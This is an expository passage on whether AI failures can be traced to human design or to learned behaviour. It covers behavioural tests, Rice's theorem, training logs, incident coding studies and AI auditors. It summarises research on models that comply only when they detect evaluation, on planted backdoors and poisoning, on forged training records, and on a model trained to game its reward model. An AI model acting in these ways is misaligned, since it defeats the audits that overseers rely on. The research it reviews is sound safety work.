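Their first theorem states that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π when given that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce π.

A program that refuses creditworthy applicants from one district may have the goal of predicting repayment and be bad at it. Its goal may instead be to keep people from that district out, or it may be to lend to them, with a planner that picks the worst available action every time. All three explanations fit every decision the program has made or ever will make. More observation, which usually helps when someone infers goals from behaviour, adds nothing here because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the policy and the environment completely.

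Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out absurd ones such as the third. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description, and found that some absurd explanations are among the simplest. One has no goal and a planner that outputs the observed behaviour. Another has a goal that rewards whatever the system does and a planner that maximises that reward. Each needs little more than a description of the behaviour, which any explanation has to contain in some form. Simplicity also can't separate a goal from its opposite, since reversing both the goal and the planner gives the same behaviour and adds almost nothing to the program's length.

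These proofs assume a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. The paper also claims that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, but this is a conjecture, supported by arguments about how intricate human biases are and how much people disagree about what is rational. It is open to doubt because goals often shorten a description. Someone who knows that a driverless car is heading for the airport can predict its detours without a list of every turn. If the conjecture is wrong, the sensible explanation might be as short as the absurd ones, but it would not be shorter, so simplicity alone would still not pick it out.

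The paper is about inferring what people want, but its first theorem does not require the agent to be human. The paper's solution is to add assumptions that observation cannot supply, such as the everyday assumption that a man who loses at chess was trying to win. An auditor of an AI system has better evidence than such assumptions, because developers usually write down the objective they trained the system on. That document is good evidence of what the developers wanted, but weaker evidence of the goal the system learned, as the CoinRun program showed.

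### Tests that cover only part of the behaviour

Real auditors never see the whole policy. Even a form with ten questions and ten possible answers to each allows ten billion different applications. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that a limited number of tests cannot distinguish a model that passes them from others that pass the same tests but may behave quite differently elsewhere. The result requires that the model receives some signal correlated with testing and is flexible enough to act on it.

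To show that such a model can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply perfectly when its input openly signalled an evaluation. The model behaved differently when the context only implied one. Because it was built for this purpose, it doesn't show how common the problem is, but the loan auditor should take the possibility seriously. She tests with pairs of almost identical forms, which real applicants rarely produce, so a program could drop its penalty whenever it receives such a pair.

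An auditor learns more from a failed test than from a passed one. If the program rejects a black applicant but approves a white applicant whose form is otherwise identical, the auditor has proved that it can discriminate, even if it treats other applicants equally. If it treats the two alike, she has learned only how it handles those two forms and others like them. Santos-Grueiro concludes that verifying more than this would require access to more than inputs and outputs.

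### Rice's theorem

A program's code determines what it does with every input, including untested ones, but a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 limits what can be learned from reading the code. As *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) summarises it, every non-trivial property of the behaviour of computer programs is undecidable. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it, and undecidable if no single procedure gives the right yes-or-no answer for every program. "Sometimes penalises an applicant for race" is one such property.

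The standard proof, which *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces, carries over easily to loans. Suppose someone had a checker that could examine any program and decide whether it ever penalises race. Take any other program X, with any input, and write a loan program that works in two steps:

1. It runs X on its input and ignores the result.
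2. If X finishes, it scores the applicant and takes off 20 points if he is black.

This loan program penalises black applicants if X finishes, but if X runs forever, it never reaches the second step and penalises nobody. We could therefore use the checker's answer to tell whether X ever finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program and input, so the checker cannot exist.

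*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) applies the theorem to AI models by adding a "judge", a function that accepts or rejects each output given the input. No procedure can decide for every model whether the judge would accept its outputs. This limit applies to AI examiners as well as human ones, because an AI examiner is itself a program.

The theorem shows only that no procedure can decide every program. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out that this leaves open whether some procedure can decide a particular one. Model A, for example, contains a short rule, and a competent reader can settle the question in minutes. Engineers can also write programs that are easy to check, for instance by never giving them race or postcode.

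Many learned models also do not meet the main assumption of Rice's theorem, that a program may run forever. A loan model with fixed weights performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications and then stops. If its form allows a limited number of answers, an auditor could in principle try every combination. In practice there are too many combinations to try, and other kinds of model have far more possible inputs, such as documents or images, though better tools or faster computers can reduce this obstacle. AI agents that write and run their own programs come closer to the general case that the theorem covers.

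Rice's theorem is also of limited use for attribution because it covers only properties that depend on the results a program computes. Two programs with identical results must either both have such a property or both lack it. Models B and C have identical results, yet a programmer wrote one penalty and a learning procedure produced the other. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the property "written by hand", and nobody can cite it as proof that human and learned causes are impossible to tell apart. The history of B and C may have left no trace in the program, but an investigator can make up for that with evidence from outside it.

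### Behaviour that someone planted

A bank that deliberately built in a penalty might also try to hide it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) recounts cryptographic research showing that a developer can plant some behaviours in a model that nobody can feasibly detect by inspecting it. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) claims to extend this result to examiners with unlimited computing power. An inspection that finds nothing therefore cannot rule out deliberate design.

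The result does not extend to every way of planting a behaviour. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers an attacker who can only tamper with the labels on training examples, so that the model learns to misbehave when its input meets a hidden condition. Because the model learns the condition from examples, an investigator who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and reconstruct the condition. In experiments with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no case in which the planted behaviour both worked and resisted reconstruction.

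This helps mainly after the behaviour has come to light, because the investigator needs examples of inputs that trigger it to reconstruct the hidden condition, and she may get them only from an incident or a lucky test. But a reconstructed condition can be strong evidence about its origin. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a company that sells a fraud detector to a tax office, then charges tax evaders for small changes to their address that make the detector pass their returns. It is hard to see how a program could learn to do that from honest tax records.

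Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for certain tasks, it is possible to remove a planted behaviour without ever detecting it. The correct answers in these tasks must follow a regular enough pattern, such as one close to a straight-line relationship. The tax office could use such a method to protect itself, but a prosecutor would not learn from it whether anyone had planted anything, because the procedure is the same either way.

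### Different data, same weights

To learn a model's history, an auditor would naturally look at the training record, which stores the data, objectives, code versions and intermediate versions of the model. The weights cannot replace this record, because two datasets with no example in common can lead to the same weights, as Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. They were studying companies that claim to have removed someone's data from a model, but the result applies to any claim about what a model learned from.

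Training usually processes a small batch of examples at a time and adjusts each weight by the average of the changes computed from them. If two examples give changes of 2 and 8, the average is 5, the same as for two quite different examples that give 4 and 6. A dishonest bank could therefore keep its model but replace the embarrassing examples in its training record with harmless ones that produce almost the same adjustments.

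A detailed training log stores intermediate versions of the model, along with the batch and settings for each step, so a verifier can start from one version, repeat the step and compare the result with the next version. According to Thudi and colleagues, a match shows that the recorded history is plausible, but it does not rule out other histories that could have produced the same model.

Later work suggests that false histories are harder to pass off than this implies. Honestly repeating a computation rarely gives exactly the same result, because computers round their sums and different machines may add the same numbers in a different order. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured these discrepancies and compared them with those left by existing forgery methods. The discrepancies from forgery were often several orders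 of magnitude larger, so a verifier who knows the normal level of error would catch such forgeries.

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, explain why good substitutes are so rare. A substitute has to reproduce the adjustment to every weight at once, and a model has a great many weights. Let ε be the error that the verifier tolerates and d the number of values that describe an example, such as the pixels of a picture. Let r be, roughly, the number of directions in which an example can change with little effect on the adjustment. Under fairly mild mathematical conditions, the share of possible examples that would serve as a substitute is at most of the order of

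ε^((d − r)/2).

If d − r is 100, making the verifier's tolerance ten times stricter shrinks this limit by a factor of 10^50. But a forger can search for or construct examples instead of drawing them at random. Dixit and colleagues reply that such examples would look so unlike ordinary data that statistical tests could in principle detect them. Nobody has shown that these tests would work against every future method. A record that the bank could not alter afterwards would be safer than one that a verifier has to test for forgery.

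A reliable log could distinguish model B from model C. If an engineer typed the postcode penalty into the weights after training, the final version would not follow from the last recorded step. But the log would not show motive. It might prove that model B learned its penalty from the bank's past decisions, but not whether the bank chose those decisions because they were convenient or because they were biased.

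### Training the model again

An investigator who has the data, the code and enough computing power can also retrain the model. If she removes one prejudiced loan officer's past decisions from the data and the penalty disappears, those decisions contributed to it. Retraining comes closer to the question of attribution than paired tests, which change an applicant and hold the model fixed, because it changes something people did when they made the model. Other methods use the training history to estimate the same effect with less computation.

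One new training run is not enough to show what effect the suspect data had. Repeating the same training can give slightly different weights, as Suliman and colleagues found, and training often involves random choices too. The investigator should train several models with the suspect data and several without it, then check whether the difference between the two groups is larger than the variation within each.

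Retraining can also test a claim by the bank that its program learned the postcode penalty. If ten runs on the recorded data all produce a penalty of about 20 points, the claim is credible, although an engineer could still have typed in the number that training would have produced. If none of the runs produces a penalty, either the record is incomplete or someone added the penalty another way.

Even full access may not lead to proof in court. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) assumes the defendant cooperates and hands over the documentation, training data and logs. Using invented cases about cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in schools, it argues that an expert would still have difficulty proving a fault or a defect, partly because learned models rely on statistical associations and behave unpredictably in unfamiliar conditions.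 The table below therefore shows the most that can be established with each kind of access, assuming the material is genuine and complete.

| Access | What it can settle | What it leaves open | The loan programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Whether changing one input changes the decision in the cases tested | Behaviour in untested cases, the system's goal, and the origin of the behaviour | Separates A from B, but never B from C |
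| Internals (code and weights) | Whether a hand-written rule produced the act and, in simple models, which inputs count and by how much | Where a weight came from, and whether someone hid a behaviour in the model | Separates B from C only if C's penalty is visible as code |
| Training record | Which data, objective and code people used, and whether the recorded steps lead to the final weights | Why people made those choices, and whether a skilled forger could have produced the same record | Separates B from C if the log covers every change to the weights |
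| Ability to retrain | Whether the behaviour still appears after a change to the data, objective or settings | Whether the original training followed the recorded procedure, and what its makers intended | Shows whether the bank's data would have taught B its penalty |

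## How well people identify the cause of a failure

People may miss the cause of a failure even when the evidence could settle it. Studies of how well people do measure three tasks that are easy to confuse: noticing that something went wrong, explaining which input or component produced the error, and assigning the error to what people designed or to what the system learned. For example, a clerk might notice that a bank's program refused a creditworthy applicant, and an engineer might explain that his postcode caused the refusal, while neither knows whether a programmer wrote the postcode penalty or the program learned it. Most of the experiments measure noticing, and very few come close to measuring assigning.

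### Planted faults and transparent models

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations help people find faults in image classifiers. They planted the faults themselves so that they could mark each answer right or wrong. Some faults were in the training data, such as wrong labels or backgrounds that predicted the label. Others were in the model, where random weights replaced trained ones, or in the inputs, which were unlike the training data.

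Fifty-four participants played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs, the breed the model predicted for each, and a feature attribution, an image highlighting the pixels that most influenced the prediction. When rating whether the company should sell the model, they made little use of the highlighted pixels and judged mainly by whether the predicted breed was right. This is a sensible way to reject a model with random weights, which gets many breeds wrong, but it does little to catch a model that gets the breed right by relying on the background. The task tested only whether participants noticed a faulty model, since they didn't have to identify the cause of the fault.

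A 2022 follow-up by Adebayo and colleagues studied a harder case, in which the user does not know what kind of fault to expect. They trained models to rely on an irrelevant signal, such as a tag in the corner of an X-ray or a slight blur, and checked whether three types of explanation revealed it. The explanations were ineffective when the user did not already know the signal, especially if it was the blur. Feature attributions also sometimes pointed to a signal that the model did not use. The study mainly evaluated the explanations rather than the people using them, but it suggests that an auditor who has not thought of postcodes may not find the postcode penalty by looking at explanations.

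*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people do better with a model simple enough to read. Across several experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw the model's weights and could check the calculation themselves, while others saw only the predictions of an identical model. When the model used just two facts about each apartment, people who saw the weights were better at working out what it would predict. But seeing the weights made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes on unusual apartments, apparently because they had too much to look at. Opacity cannot explain this result, because the whole model fitted on one screen.

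### Automation bias

People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when the evidence in front of them contradicts it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured it in 2023 with 27 radiologists, who read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82 and 46 per cent.

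Training in using AI does not seem to remove the problem. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken such training diagnosed written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases. These doctors scored about 73 per cent, while the others scored about 85 per cent. Every doctor received advice, so the trial does not show how well they would have done without it.

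Both experiments measured whether participants noticed an error that they could have found by examining the case themselves. Reviewing an AI system's explanation of why a loan program failed is harder, because the reviewer may have no patient or mammogram to check it against. Etzioni and Etzioni give humans the final say over their AI Guardians, and these results suggest that those humans would often accept a Guardian's confident but mistaken explanation.

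### Reading what agents did

In the earlier experiments, people looked at predictions and at highlighted pixels. AI agents now often leave a readable transcript of the steps they took, the tools they called and the results they received. This makes it much more practical to explain a failure, although the transcripts can be very long.

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) studies AI judges that decide whether agents operating phone apps completed their tasks. In a small test, two human raters independently sorted 30 of the judges' mistakes into seven root causes and agreed on 29. The remaining mistake was a borderline case that plausibly fitted two categories.

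Researchers usually report such results as Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two coders agree beyond what luck would produce. It is

κ = (P − C) / (1 − C),

where P is the share of cases on which they agree and C is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. If two coders agree on 80 cases out of 100 and would agree on 60 by chance, kappa is (0.80 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60), or 0.5. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a common convention calls anything above 0.8 almost perfect. Kappa says nothing about accuracy, because two coders can make the same mistake.

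The two raters who assessed the phone agents' judges reached a kappa of 0.957, but they had the task, the full transcript, the judges' reasoning and the true outcome, so they did not have to detect the errors themselves. The paper credits the high agreement to categories that described concrete, observable behaviour. The raters explained the errors but did not identify whether they came from design or learning.

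Mert Cemri and colleagues reported similar agreement on harder material in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). Expert annotators read transcripts from groups of AI agents working together, which averaged more than 15,000 lines, and sorted the failures into 14 types with a kappa of 0.88. One group of types, called specification issues, includes cases where an agent disobeys its instructions, so two annotators can agree on the label without agreeing that a person specified anything badly. The length of these transcripts is one reason researchers are trying to automate failure attribution.

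The experiment closest to a test of how well people identify a failure's cause is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from the program that rated its answers in training, even where that program gave high scores for silly reasons, such as a recipe containing chocolate. Four teams who knew neither the objective nor how the model had been trained then looked for worrying behaviour and its causes. Three teams found the objective, using methods that included searching the training data and analysing the model's internal activity. The fourth team, which could only send inputs and read outputs, did not.

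Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from the effect of skill. The teams were also specialists with research tools, whereas the Etzionis' argument is about "unassisted" inspectors. They knew they were playing an auditing game, and they did not have to decide whether the objective was an accident, because the experimenters had planted it through training. Even so, the result is evidence against the claim that people cannot trace a learned behaviour to its source.

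### The MIT causal scheme

Most people who study real failures have no transcript and work from news reports. The AI Incident Database collects such reports and labels them under several schemes. One of them, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed to classify AI risks, comes close to asking whether a human or a machine was the cause. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines its three parts:

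- Entity: whether the risk is due to a decision or action by an AI system, by humans, or by something else or something ambiguous.
- Intent: whether it was an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal.
- Timing: whether it occurred before or after the system's release.

The table shows how the AI Incident Database divides 988 incidents. The last column gives the agreement expected if two coders assigned labels at random in these proportions.

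| Part | Number of incidents | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI 699, human 281, other 8 | 58% |
| Intent | Unintentional 560, intentional 416, other 12 | 50% |
| Timing | After release 958, before release 22, other 8 | 94% |

The entity label records what a report presents as the main cause of an incident. The two main labels overlap, so the 71 per cent figure does not show that AI systems rather than people caused those incidents. "AI" covers the system's own decisions and actions, while "human" covers choosing poor training data. A coder could give the bank's refusals either label, depending on whether they think of the refusal itself or the prejudiced loan records. A coder could also reasonably assign the CoinRun failure to either, because the wider MIT classification describes reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation as ways in which humans may introduce misaligned behaviour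 during development.

The intent label does not record whose intention it was. When a fraudster uses a deepfake to steal money, the incident is labelled intentional, although the developers of the video software may have meant no harm. Malicious use is the largest risk category in the database, with 283 incidents, so the total of 416 intentional incidents does not reliably show how often developers deliberately design harmful behaviour.

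An AI system also chose the labels. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool in which a language model summarises the reports on each incident, classifies it and writes a short justification. In spot-checks, the tool's rating of harm severity differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20 per cent of incidents. Mylius gives no similar figure for entity or intent.

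MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a more systematic check. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. This consensus served as the answer key for eight language models. The comparison combines entity, intent and timing into one score over 30 judgements. There appears to be no published agreement figure for entity alone or intent alone, the two parts that bear on attribution.

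The combined score could hide much disagreement. Almost every incident in the database happened after release, so coders will nearly always agree on timing. If the two reviewers agreed on timing in all ten cases but on entity and intent in only six each, they would still match on 22 of 30 judgements, or 73 per cent. The score is also a plain percentage, which, unlike kappa, is not corrected for chance agreement.

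All eight models matched the consensus on these causal questions more often than the reviewers had matched each other. But the comparison favors the models, because a disagreement between two reviewers counts as a miss, while a model's answer counts as a hit if it matches the one they later settle on. The reviewers were also told to use only the reports, so a model can match the consensus and still be wrong about the cause if journalists misunderstood the incident.

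Another set of labels in the AI Incident Database classifies 72 of 100 incidents as accidents, 4 as deliberate or expected, and 24 as unclear, so intent may be impossible to judge from about a quarter of such reports. The MIT labels leave intent open in just 12 of 988 cases. The two sets cover different incidents, but a tool that so rarely labels intent as unclear is probably assigning some labels without enough evidence.

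### Coders who work from the outside

Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, accept that outsiders seldom know the exact causes of an incident, and ask annotators to mark every label as "known" or "potential". An annotator starts with the system's purpose, which the news report nearly always gives. She then looks up similar systems in the database and uses her expertise to infer how this one probably worked and what technical fault probably caused the harm.

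In a first batch of 41 incidents, 51 per cent of the labels were marked "potential", meaning they were informed guesses, rather than "known". That figure includes the labels for the system's purpose, which are easy to assign. If all of those were "known", about 61 per cent of the remaining labels, for methods and causes, were guesses. Each incident received nearly four technical causes on average, which fits the earlier point that failures rarely have only one. Annotators rely partly on how others labelled similar incidents, so a wrong guess about one translation program can make the same guess look more likely for the next.

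People who classify incidents also find it harder to agree on causes than on harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 1,331 published incidents involving children and compared two people's independent labels on 150 of them. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa, was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the way the system failed. The usual threshold for firm conclusions is 0.80, so the paper treats every result that depends on the failure labels as provisional. One of the hardest distinctions was between improper and malicious use, which depends on intent.

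Some of the difficulty comes from having to pick one cause. In 2025, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. Jiao and colleagues record the cause closest to the harm, so they code this as a reliability failure of the system. They add that the error was ordinary, and that the harm was severe because nobody had to confirm the alarm before an armed response. Recording only the closest cause leaves that procedure, which people designed, out of the count.

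Coders who follow the same rule can also agree perfectly on something other than the cause. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), two coders gave the same label to all 20 incidents in a sample, for a kappa of 1.00. Two of the incidents involved legal advice or citations that a model had made up. Both coders recognised fabrication as the mechanism but labelled the incidents by their consequence, legal liability, so a count of causes based on those labels would be wrong.

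De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, go furthest in attributing failures to people. They used a language model to search reports of workplace incidents for mismatches between a system's character and its task, such as an imaginative assistant that invented court cases when a lawyer needed a practical assistant. They conclude that developers could have caused 74 per cent of these mismatches.

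The evidence for that figure is indirect. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues surveyed 197 developers about the traits they would want for each task, rather than consulting design documents or interviewing the people who built the systems. They attributed a mismatch to design when the surveyed developers preferred a different trait from the workers. This shows that developers and workers have different preferences, which at most makes it plausible that a particular designer chose badly. Two researchers checked the language model's answers by marking whether they agreed with them. Their kappa was 0.87, but they had seen the model's answers first, which is the situation that produces automation bias.

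### Engineers with internal records

People inside a company can do much better. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) studied 156 serious incidents that occurred between April and June 2025 in Microsoft's service for running AI models, using incident records, engineers' reports written after each failure, and logs of errors, delays and capacity. Five engineers each labelled about 31 incidents. A second, independent labelling of 31 incidents drawn from the whole set agreed with the first at a kappa of 0.89, though the sample was small and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.75 to 1.

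The labels in this study name the part of the service that failed. About 60 per cent of the incidents were failures of the inference engine, the software that loads and runs a model, mostly because requests timed out or machines ran out of resources. Another 20 per cent were infrastructure faults such as broken computers, 16 per cent were faults in a model's configuration, and 4 per cent were operational, such as badly set alerts. The engineers explained failures very consistently, but a timeout is much easier to recognise than a learned prejudice. No label covers behaviour that a model learned, so the engineers never had to tell a programming error from a decision the model learned.

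When an incident had several causes, their rule was to choose whichever came first in the incident summary. This is close to the opposite of choosing the cause nearest the harm, so the two rules could give the same event different labels even if everyone agreed on the facts. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) reports even higher agreement on root causes, 0.93, but its two labellers went through several rounds and adopted the best result.

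Noticing a failure was a separate problem from finding its cause, even with good monitoring. Automatic alarms missed 41 of the 156 incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues studied. A loan program that discriminates would probably set off none of these alarms, because it returns a valid answer on time.

### Human ability or missing records

The table compares coders who had different material to work with.

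| Study | What the coders read | What they labelled | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | Published reports | Type of failure | 0.67 (alpha) |
| Ranganathan and colleagues | Internal records and logs | Part of the service that failed | 0.89 (kappa) |
| *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* | Full transcripts and true outcomes | Reason for a judge's mistake | 0.957 (kappa) |

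Agreement is higher where the records are better, which suggests that missing information limits outsiders. But the categories also differ in how much judgment they require. Whether a request timed out is a matter of fact, while the coders of children's incidents had to decide whether a failure broke a social norm or a formal rule. A fairer test would give the same coders the same incidents twice, first with only the press reports and then with the internal records. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

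Expertise makes some difference. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, had three people describe five attacks on AI systems using a standard form. Their descriptions overlapped by 0.71 on average, where 1 means identical labels. They disagreed most about how to classify harms, a subject in which two of the three had much less background than the third. Experts who commented on the form complained that it includes questions about facts that the person reporting does not know or that a company would not want to share.

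Some of the records an investigator needs may never have been made. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, list the information needed to find a cause. The technical information includes how people used the system, what actions an agent took and how its task or permissions changed, and the organisational information includes later design changes, documented safeguards and who approved what. They warn that the memory systems of current agents may not preserve enough to reconstruct an incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) models its approach on aviation, where investigators use a standard scheme for human factors and have extensive data on accidents and near misses.

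Missing records, then, seem to be the bigger obstacle to explaining a failure, since people with full transcripts or logs usually agree on what went wrong. But the doctors and the people estimating apartment prices failed to notice errors even though they had all the information they needed, so more records would not have helped them. More detail may make errors harder to notice.

Almost no research has tested whether people can tell if a failure came from design or learning. None of the coding studies checked its labels against a known cause, and the experiments with planted faults mostly asked people whether a model was defective. The main exception is the auditing game, in which the teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded. This supports the view that people probably cannot identify the cause from a failure's outward behaviour alone, but that specialists with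 tools and records sometimes can. That is a narrower claim than the Etzionis made in 2016.

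## AI systems as auditors of other AI systems

Few specialists can find where a model's behaviour came from, and each can examine only a few systems. Etzioni and Etzioni wanted AI systems to do this work, but in 2016 nobody could test how well they would do it. Researchers now plant a fault or a hidden behaviour in a system, let an AI auditor look for it, and compare the auditor's answer with what they planted.

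### The case for AI overseers

An AI auditor can get through far more material than a person. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), an automated auditor probed five models at Anthropic and produced about 2,100 transcripts. The human auditor had two hours to reach a verdict, which would have left less than four seconds to read each transcript. One of the agents in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) holds hundreds of probing conversations at once.

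AI auditors can also repeat an investigation from scratch. People cannot search for the same hidden behaviour twice, because after the first search they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent investigate each of 56 models 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, more than 11,000 investigations in total. Repeating investigations this many times lets researchers measure how often an auditor succeeds, whereas the 2025 auditing game with four human teams could show only that success was possible.

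People cannot understand a model's activations without tools that translate them. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic, and an activation oracle is a model trained to describe activations in ordinary language. An AI auditor can apply such tools to every word of a conversation. The output is still hard to use, and Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter it in several stages because it was too long and noisy for their agent.

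All these advantages increase how much an auditor can examine. They don't guarantee that it will reach the right answer, and the first systematic results were poor.

### Which agent failed, and when

Who&When, a test that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, contains 184 logs of tasks that groups of AI agents failed to complete. Each log lists the steps taken and the agent that took each one. For every log, annotators marked the decisive error, the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the task succeed. Such an error has a degree of responsibility of 1 on the Chockler–Halpern scale. An AI judge reads the log and must name that step and the agent responsible.

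Zhang and colleagues tried three methods of finding the error in a log. In the first, the judge reads the whole log and answers at once. In the second, it reads one step at a time and stops at the step it identifies as the error. In the third, it decides which half of the log contains the error, then repeats this on the chosen half until a single step remains. Du and Chen (2026) report in *Audita* that the best accuracy was 53.5 per cent for identifying the agent responsible and 14.2 per cent for identifying the step.

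Accuracy has improved a good deal since then. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reran the three original methods with newer models and compared them with its own method. The table gives the results for one of those models, GLM-5.2.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Best results in 2025, with the models of that time | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Whole log at once, GLM-5.2 | 62.5% | 17.9% |
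| One step at a time, GLM-5.2 | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| Repeated halving, GLM-5.2 | 54.9% | 31.5% |
| DeFA, GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% |

DeFA first works out which steps depended on which earlier ones, for example because an agent used a number that another agent had looked up. It then marks suspicious steps and traces each one backwards to its sources and forwards to its effects. In one log, a web-browsing agent retrieved a table of the highest-earning films at step 12. At step 16, a second agent compared two rankings, and at step 19 the group answered that five films appeared in both, when the correct answer was six. The table from step 12 was right, but the second agent had overlooked *Demon Slayer*, which ranked tenth, and counted the film below it instead. DeFA attributed the error to step 16, as the annotators had.

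Much of the improvement comes from how the log is presented to the judge. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) first only grouped consecutive steps by the same agent, leaving the text unchanged. The share of errors that Claude Sonnet 4 located exactly rose from 21 to 48 per cent. Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, gained only about two percentage points, probably because it was already identifying the structure without the grouping. AI judges, like the human coders in the previous section, evidently do better with well-organised records.

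The overall figures combine two kinds of log with very different results. Bakish and colleagues' full method found the exact step in 55.2 per cent of the logs from agent groups assembled by an algorithm, but in only 29.3 per cent of the logs from groups designed by hand. An earlier method using GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had already found it in 29.3 per cent of the logs from hand-designed groups. Stronger models therefore seem to have helped least with the systems that most resemble what a company would build. However, only 58 logs came from hand-designed groups, so a difference of a few points means little.

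A judge that misses the exact step may still be useful to an engineer who planned to read the neighbouring steps anyway. With GLM-5.2, the simplest method came within three steps of the error in 68.5 per cent of the logs, and DeFA in 71.7 per cent. A near miss might matter more to a court deciding which of two suppliers was responsible, because agents from different companies may have taken neighbouring steps.

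Some of the judges' answers that were scored as wrong may be defensible, because a failure can have more than one reasonable explanation and Who&When lists only one. In the film example, someone could argue that the agent that gave the final answer should have checked the count.

A judge could score perfectly on this test without identifying the cause of any failure. An answer such as "the second agent, at step 16" gives only a location in a log. The agent may have overlooked the film because of a habit its model learned in training, because its developer told it to be brief, or because the software around it cut the table short. The log is consistent with all three explanations, and Who&When doesn't require the judge to choose among them.

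### Planted errors leave clues

The annotators of Who&When had to work out the decisive error from the log, so they could be wrong too. *Who&When Pro*, a larger successor with 12,326 failed runs, avoids this by planting the errors. The researchers take a successful run, replay it exactly up to a certain step, introduce an error there and let the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), they keep the result only if the task now fails. They therefore know which step caused the failure and which of 18 kinds of error it was, such as inventing a fact or calling a tool with the wrong settings.

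Judges do far better on these runs. Deng and colleagues tested judges on 300 of them. With the same model, reading the whole log at once found 69.7 per cent of the decisive steps, compared with 17.9 per cent in Who&When. DeFA found 80.3 per cent of the steps and 85.4 per cent of the responsible agents. It was much less successful at identifying the kind of error, which it named correctly in only 41.0 per cent of the runs, though this was still well above the other methods.

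The high scores may be due largely to how the researchers planted the errors. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, looked at 311 runs by ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games. In one run, the agent declared that a book was ready to be put in its place, although an earlier step had recorded that the book was not there. To recognise this as an error, a judge has to compare the two steps. Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier that used only the word counts from one step at a time, so it could not compare steps. It picked the right step in all 311 runs, relying most on common words such as "already", "so" and "now".

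An even cruder rule, choosing the last step that has any written reasoning, worked almost as well. It gives the right answer in 310 of the 311 runs, regardless of what the reasoning says. The rule works because ALFAgent normally writes out its reasoning at each step, but the way the researchers planted the errors happened to stop it from doing so afterwards.

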